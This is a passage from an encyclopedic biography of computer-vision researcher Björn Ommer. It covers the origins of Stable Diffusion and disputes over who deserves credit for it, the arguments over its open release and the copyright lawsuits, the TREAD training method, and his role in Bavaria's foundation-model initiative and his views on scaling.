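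The finished model was small by the standards of the time. Its U-Net has 860 million parameters and its text encoder has 123 million. Stability AI put the model's memory use at 6.9 gigabytes in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, an amount many home graphics cards could provide. According to ActuIA, about 1,000 researchers were offered access from 10 August 2022, and the public release followed on 22 August.

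The model's weights were released openly, so anyone could download the trained parameters, run the model and modify it. The terms of the researchers' version had forbidden passing the weights on. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced these terms with a licence that allows commercial use but bans certain purposes, including harassment, exploiting minors, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must impose the same bans on recipients. Esser also added a filter for explicit images and an invisible watermark, and advised against using the weights in products without further safeguards.

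### Who deserves the credit

Three organisations had a claim to Stable Diffusion, and each described its origin a little differently.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, published for the research release, credited Esser at Runway and Rombach at LMU with leading the work. It listed EleutherAI (a group of open-source AI researchers), LAION and the company's own team as supporters. The company's post on the public release mentioned neither CompVis nor Runway.

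LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credits Ommer's group with the algorithm and Stability AI with the servers, but leaves out Runway. The README in the group's own CompVis/stable-diffusion repository credits a collaboration with Stability AI and Runway, and thanks Stability AI for a "compute donation".

The disagreement became public in October 2022, when Runway released version 1.5 of the model. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c, a staff member at Hugging Face, the website that hosted the model, announced that Stability AI had asked for its removal, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach. He attributed the model to Esser and Rombach, described the latent diffusion paper as work "that we created and published", and thanked Stability AI for the computing power. Stability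 AI withdrew its request. On 2 November, Mostaque wrote in a post that Stable Diffusion had come from CompVis at LMU. Ommer Lab reproduces the post on *Stable Diffusion in the Press*.

Ommer was still dissatisfied the following year. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) quotes him telling Forbes that Stability AI had "jumped on this wagon only later on" and that a company with a large press department "can rebrand history". As far as he knew, Stability AI hadn't been aware of the work when his group created it.

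That is plausible for latent diffusion, which the group published eight months before the release. It can't apply to the weights released in August 2022, which Rombach and Esser trained on Stability AI's machines. Much of the dispute comes from using one name for both the method and the trained model. Valenzuela also gives Runway generous credit by saying "we". The project page for *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022) lists Esser as the only author at Runway and the other four at LMU and Heidelberg.

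Ommer is listed last on the paper, where computer vision papers usually put the head of the group. He led the laboratory in which Rombach and Blattmann did their doctoral work, and the paper continues research he had pursued with Esser and Rombach for years. His place in the list doesn't show that he devised the method, wrote the code or trained the model. A note on the paper lists Rombach and Blattmann as equal first authors, and the model card names Rombach and Esser as the developers of Stable Diffusion. Ommer led the research group that developed the method, so a German headline on the group's press page oversimplifies his role by calling him the inventor of Stable Diffusion.

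### The argument over open release

Ommer favored releasing the model so that more people could do this research. In LMU Munich's *Structures in the fog* (2023), he said his basic question was how to build a powerful tool that is freely accessible and runs on hardware everyone can afford. At the time, Google and Meta kept their image generators closed, and OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service. The companies cited the risk of pornography and fake news. Ommer replied that, taken further, this reasoning would leave "only a small handful of tech companies" able to pursue the research. He added that software improves when many capable people can build on open code.

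His reply identifies a real drawback of secrecy but doesn't answer the objection about abuse. Four days before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported concern that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures. Rombach and colleagues had themselves warned that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier to produce, and that deepfakes disproportionately affect women. The public release came with a filter, but anyone running the code at home could remove it. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developers have no practical way to do this to a copy on someone else's computer.

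Rombach and Esser stated in the Stable Diffusion model card that the training dataset, LAION-5B, contained adult material. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it also included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change models already trained on the original.

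#### Copyright

LAION had not asked the owners of the images for permission. In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California, and their lawyers called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool". That description fits the image puzzles that Ommer and Buhmann made in 2007 by pasting together stored patches, but Stable Diffusion works differently. Its weights take up a few gigabytes and it trained on roughly two billion images, which leaves a couple of bytes per image, far too little to store them all. But Rombach and Esser reported that the model had partly memorised images that appeared repeatedly in the training data.

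Ommer told LMU that he only wanted to give people a better tool for their own creativity, not to turn the computer into an automatic artist or make artists unemployed. This addresses artists' fear of losing their jobs, but not their complaint about consent.

The artists later added Runway as a defendant in *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed their main copyright claims to proceed but did not decide whether the training was lawful.

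Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in Britain and the United States. According to Knowing Machines' *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty claims in the American case that Stability AI trained the model on more than 12 million Getty photographs and that some generated pictures carry a distorted Getty watermark. Getty moved that case to California in August 2025. It dropped its claim about the training during the British trial and largely lost the British case in November 2025. The High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the photographs, though Getty won a narrow point about the watermarks. Ommer and LMU were not defendants in any of these suits.

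### Stability AI and Black Forest Labs

Stable Diffusion quickly brought investment to Stability AI, which raised $101 million in the autumn of 2022 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to The Decoder. Rombach, Blattmann, Esser and Lorenz all joined the company and developed later versions of the model. Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, was about three and a half times as large as the original. Stable Diffusion 3, which the company previewed in February 2024, still worked in a latent space but replaced the U-Net with a transformer.

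By then the company had spent heavily on research without finding a workable business model, and had left cloud computing bills unpaid. Fortune (2024) reported in March that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive after quarrels with investors and waves of departures among senior staff.

Rombach, Blattmann and Esser then founded Black Forest Labs, while Ommer stayed at LMU. The company launched in August 2024 with a family of image generators called FLUX.1. It published the weights of some versions but offered the strongest only as a paid service, which made FLUX.1 less open than the 2022 release. In December 2025 the company announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. Salesforce Ventures, one of its investors, lists it as a private company with all three men as co-founders.

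## Research, prizes and public roles in Munich since 2022

*Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models* (2022) let a diffusion model draw on a searchable collection of images instead of holding everything in its weights. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where Ommer is a principal investigator, lists his group's publications from late 2022 onwards in *Research Group Björn Ommer*, and this paper is the only one there by Blattmann and Rombach. After the two left, Ommer continued with other researchers, including Felix Krause, Stefan Andreas Baumann, Ming Gui and Timy Phan. The list has 22 entries for 2026, six of them at CVPR.

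### Cheaper training with TREAD

Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor-hours to train. Researchers soon found ways to adapt such a model or run it faster with little computation, but training a new one still required a lot. In *TREAD*, presented at ICCV in October 2025, Krause, Phan and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by letting parts of an image skip some of the network's layers.

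They started from the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), a widely used design that replaces the U-Net with a transformer. During training, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells. DiT groups these cells into 2-by-2 squares, which gives 256 tokens, each a list of numbers for one small region. In every layer, the network compares each token with all 256, including itself, which takes 65,536 comparisons, and then processes each token separately.

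An older way to save computation, called masking, removes some tokens and fills the gaps with learned placeholders. The network never gets back the information in the missing tokens. TREAD removes tokens only for a while:

1. The first layers process all 256 tokens.
2. The program sets half of them aside at random, and the next layers process only the other 128.
3. The program puts the missing tokens back unchanged, and the remaining layers process all 256.

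Krause and colleagues call this routing. For a route that skips layers *i* to *j*:

skipping token: value after layer *j* = value before layer *i*

other token: value after layer *j* = *L*ⱼ(… *L*ᵢ(value before layer *i*))

Here *L*ᵢ is the calculation in layer *i*. The layers that half the tokens skip need only a quarter of the comparisons (128² = 16,384) and half of the other work. Because every token returns before the end, a single loss covers the whole image. It is the same kind of squared error as in latent diffusion, except that the network estimates the clean code instead of the noise. When generating images, the trained model sends all tokens through all layers, so TREAD reduces the computation needed for training but doesn't speed up generation.

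Neighbouring layers in a trained transformer produce very similar outputs, so a later layer can work with tokens that come straight from an earlier one. Krause and colleagues argue that skipping layers even helps, because it forces the early layers to produce output that the later layers can use directly. When they trained a network with a route from layer 3 to layer 8, the output of layer 2 came to resemble that of the skipped layers, which fits their explanation. Longer routes also gave better images.

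They tested TREAD on ImageNet, mostly with half the tokens skipping some layers. The table compares it with plain DiT and three other improved transformers. Lower FIDs are better.

| Model | Passes through the training images | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 1,400 | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| MaskDiT (masking) | 1,600 | 5.69 | 2.28 |
| MDT (masking) | 1,300 | 6.23 | 1.79 |
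| SiT | 1,400 | 8.61 | 2.06 |
| DiT with TREAD | 160 | 4.96 | – |
| DiT with TREAD | 220 | – | 2.76 |
| DiT with TREAD | 680 | 3.93 | – |
| DiT with TREAD | 740 | – | 2.09 |

According to Krause and colleagues, TREAD reached DiT's best unguided score 37 times faster. It ran 3.03 training steps per second against DiT's 1.86, a 1.6-fold gain, and the remaining factor of about 23 came from needing fewer steps. At these speeds, DiT's full training of 7 million steps would take about 44 days on the team's four A100 processors, while TREAD would match its score in a little over a day. Measured against DiT after 400,000 steps, the speedup was 14-fold.

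The saving is much smaller with guidance, which image generators normally use. After 220 passes, the guided TREAD model scored worse than the fully trained DiT. After 740 it scored slightly better, so it needed between a sixth and a half of DiT's passes to match it. MDT scored better still, at 1.79, though its steps took three times as long. TREAD reached 1.69 under a different setting. Without guidance, TREAD's images were also less varied than DiT's. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a model covers, was 0.60 for TREAD and 0.67 for DiT.

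Krause and colleagues also applied routing to Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the transformer, where skipping whole rows of tokens worked better than skipping random tokens. The main comparison used category labels and small images, so it doesn't show how much TREAD would save on a text-to-image model the size of Stable Diffusion. In 2026 Krause and others in the group worked on the problem of guidance in *Guiding Token-Sparse Diffusion Models*.

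### Motion and video

*What If* (2025), by Baumann, Nick Stracke, Phan and Ommer, studies motion through a few small interactions, much like the group's 2021 work on pokes. *DisMo* (2025) separates the movement in a video from whatever is moving, so a user can transfer the movement to something else. The group's software for stroke and multiple sclerosis patients had similarly separated posture from appearance.

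Several 2026 papers are about predicting motion. *Learning Long-term Motion Embeddings for Efficient Kinematics Generation* represents longer movements as compact codes, much as latent diffusion does with images. *Schrödinger's Cat* treats the future of a scene as a range of possible movements with different probabilities. Two more papers on motion and video are due in December 2026 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

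In *Artificial intelligence is like electricity* (Lüber, 2026), Ommer explained the interest in video by saying that video models give AI access to the visual world and are therefore the basis for uses in robotics, medicine and materials research. The group already has such projects. *FlowTouch* (2026), a joint paper with the roboticist Wolfram Burgard, predicts from camera images what a robot's touch sensors will register. Another 2026 paper forecasts rain over short periods. In October 2026 Ommer co-authored a study that used MRI scans to simulate more specialised PET scans for diagnosing dementia. The group also continued its work on art with a 2025 paper on how styles changed through art history.

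### Prizes

Stable Diffusion made Ommer well known outside his field. In December 2023 he gave the opening keynote at NeurIPS, titled "NextGenAI: The Delusion of Scaling and the Future of Generative AI". The newspaper WELT awarded him the German AI Prize in 2024. The Eduard Rhein Foundation, which honours work in information technology, presented him with its 2024 Technology Prize in May 2025.

He was also a finalist for the 2024 German Future Prize, the federal president's award for technology and innovation, but did not win. He shared the nomination with Anna Lukasson-Herzig of nyris, a company that makes visual search software.

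The group's paper *Concept Guidance*, which presents a way to control an image generator without training it further, received the Best Paper Award at the German Conference on Pattern Recognition in September 2026.

### University and government roles

In January 2024, Ommer joined the Bavarian AI Council, which has advised the state government since 2020. MCML's *New Appointment to the Bavarian AI Council* (2024) attributed his reputation to the diffusion model behind Stable Diffusion. By November 2025, he was the council's co-chair.

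Since 1 October 2025 he has also been LMU's Chief AI Officer. The university tasked him with expanding AI research and its transfer into practice (LMU, 2025). It wants to become Europe's leading centre for AI research, together with the Technical University of Munich and other partners. His chair also takes part in ELLIOT, a European Commission project to develop multimodal foundation models (LMU, *Launch of EU project ELLIOT for new AI foundation models*, 2025). These large models are trained on broad data of several kinds and then adapted to many tasks.

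#### The Bavarian foundation model

Ommer is scientific coordinator of the Bavarian AI Foundation Model Initiative together with Burgard, who is at the University of Technology Nuremberg. As co-chair of the council, Ommer also advises the government that funds the initiative. In January 2025, he set out the plan in *Worum es in der KI jetzt geht*, an essay for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. It describes a model that combines seeing, reading, touching and acting, which companies and public bodies can adapt to their own needs. He argued that Europeans need to take part in developing such models, because access to finished ones doesn't give them the developers' expertise.

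An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 90 submissions. The state science ministry announced the initiative's launch on 23 April 2026. It brings together 48 researchers from eleven universities. According to FAU, the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg that houses the computers, the initiative has €54.5 million for computing and 28 posts for early-career scientists.

In a written answer to the state parliament, published in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 10.02.2026* (2026), the ministry said that about 400 graphics processors (GPUs) were already in place in Erlangen and that it expected about 1,000 more to be ready by October 2026. But MCML's *Development of a New AI Foundation Model* (2026) gives 2027 as the year when researchers can start using the new systems. The October date may refer to installation rather than access, or the project may have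 been delayed. The full cluster would have more than five times as many processors as Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion.

The first two fields are health and robotics, according to UTN, Burgard's university. The health project is meant to turn each scan, tissue sample, doctor's note or other record into a list of 8,192 numbers in a shared space. Researchers could then compare the records to find out, for instance, how the signs of a disease in a scan relate to those in a written report. FAU calls the model a research instrument and leaves it to companies to build approved medical products on it.

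The ministry promised to publish the model as open source, without restrictive gatekeeping. FAU describes the same plan for the health models but also says that the initiative should keep the weights under Bavarian public control. These aims conflict because once the weights are public, Bavaria can keep running its own copy but can't control what others do with theirs, as the release of Stable Diffusion showed.

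### The scaling race

The initiative follows from views that Ommer has expressed publicly since at least 2023. Scaling means improving AI models by increasing their size, training data and computing power. In *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms*, an LMU interview from November 2023, he said that models were no longer becoming more intelligent simply by growing.

He accepted that somebody has to train a large model on broad data before anyone can adapt it to a special use. With an open model, this expensive step has to happen only once, and a hospital or a manufacturer can then adapt the model to its own data on its own machines. Stability AI had covered the cost of training Stable Diffusion, and in Bavaria the state is taking on that cost.

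In his January 2025 essay, Ommer was more positive about scaling than the title of the 2023 interview suggests. He wrote that transformers offer a robust basis because they scale well to large amounts of data, and that skill in scaling AI would matter as much to Germany's economy as its knowledge of combustion engines had. But he thought that a system needing millions of hours of training must still have limited intelligence, and he called for more efficient designs and ways of learning.

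In November 2025 Ommer said in LMU's *AI* (2025) that "real intelligence does not come about by just scaling ever higher". He argued that development had become so expensive that even large companies couldn't keep adding data and enlarging their models. They also needed new data, he said, and content providers were suing over data already used. He wanted systems to learn from fewer, better-chosen examples.

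The largest models nevertheless improved greatly over the following year. In 2026 they solved famous open problems in mathematics, and as agents they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If Ommer was predicting that large models would soon stall, he was wrong. His narrower claim about "just scaling" is harder to test, because the leading companies also improved their training methods and gave models more computation for each answer. To separate these effects, a laboratory would have to train one design at several sizes and several designs at the same size, and it would still need an agreed measure of "real intelligence".

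TREAD comes close to the second kind of comparison. Krause and colleagues kept the DiT design and its size, changed the training, and got better unguided images with far less computation. Better methods can therefore replace some computing power, at least for small images. This efficiency lets more people train a useful model, but it doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the best one, because large companies can use published methods too and may put the saved computation into training even larger models.

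### Local devices and foreign suppliers

Ommer's case for compact models also concerns who controls the computers. In 2023 he told LMU that AI providers often reserve the right to use whatever their customers enter, which rules out their services for sensitive medical data. He compared relying on overseas computing companies to Germany's earlier dependence on a single foreign energy supplier, and called for a central German computing infrastructure.

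Two years later he told LMU that his group had wanted Stable Diffusion to run on smartphones, which reduces dependence on foreign cloud providers and protects users' data. He expected people to use large foundation models mostly through smaller applications, since a task like dictating an email doesn't need a model with many billions of parameters. The hardest tasks still need models far too large for a phone, so local models remove only part of the dependence on cloud providers. In May 2026, when Bavaria's AI initiative was in the news, he again argued that efficient models would open AI to start-ups and smaller organisations, as MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured in Bavaria’s AI Initiative on Tagesschau* (2026) reported.

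That month he also told Lüber that Germany might not be well placed in the race for computing power but didn't have to join it. He saw the country's strengths in industrial AI, where companies have specialised data and direct contact with customers.

Bavaria's new processors come from the American company Nvidia, and in October 2026 the German federal government announced its own deal with Nvidia. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues assessed the deal in separate statements in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (2026). Ommer called it a necessary bridge. He argued that Europe needs powerful chips to develop its own AI, so for now it should buy American ones while keeping control of the data and operation and building up alternatives. He also urged Europe to choose its field carefully, because leading language models cost far more to train, run and secure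 than models for other kinds of data.

Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, also preferred efficient models and industrial uses to ever larger language models. But he thought capital, entrepreneurship and lighter regulation mattered more than computing capacity, and that even hundreds of millions of euros would be too little. By that standard, Bavaria's €54.5 million can pay for useful research and specialised models but won't make the state independent.

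### From information to knowledge

Ommer often describes AI as a way to move from an information society to a knowledge society. He told LMU that people have more information than they can use, and that AI can connect scattered pieces of it into "actionable knowledge" for a particular person. He gave Lüber the example of a daily briefing like those company bosses and heads of state receive. A user could ask how a news item affects their own plans.

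Such a briefing works only if the system knows a lot about the user. Ommer pointed out in his essay that this knowledge makes personal assistants valuable to their providers, which are running short of new training data. He asked for legal rules and for openness about which data the provider receives. Running the assistant locally would help with privacy, but not with every problem of personalisation. Ommer has also asked how far an AI should adapt to its user and when it should disagree. In October 2026 he contributed to a WELT article on the risks of an AI that always agrees.

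He has been more cautious about claims for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. In the essay he wrote that knowledge and intelligence don't automatically lead to sensible behaviour. In September 2026 he spoke to the broadcaster n-tv about superintelligence and, according to MCML, called human misuse the most tangible risk today. Open release makes misuse harder to prevent, so this view weakens the case for the open models he prefers. In the essay he compared AI to a magnifying glass that makes existing problems, such as biased data, more obvious. He saw European law as part of the remedy and wrote that the hard part was enforcing it.
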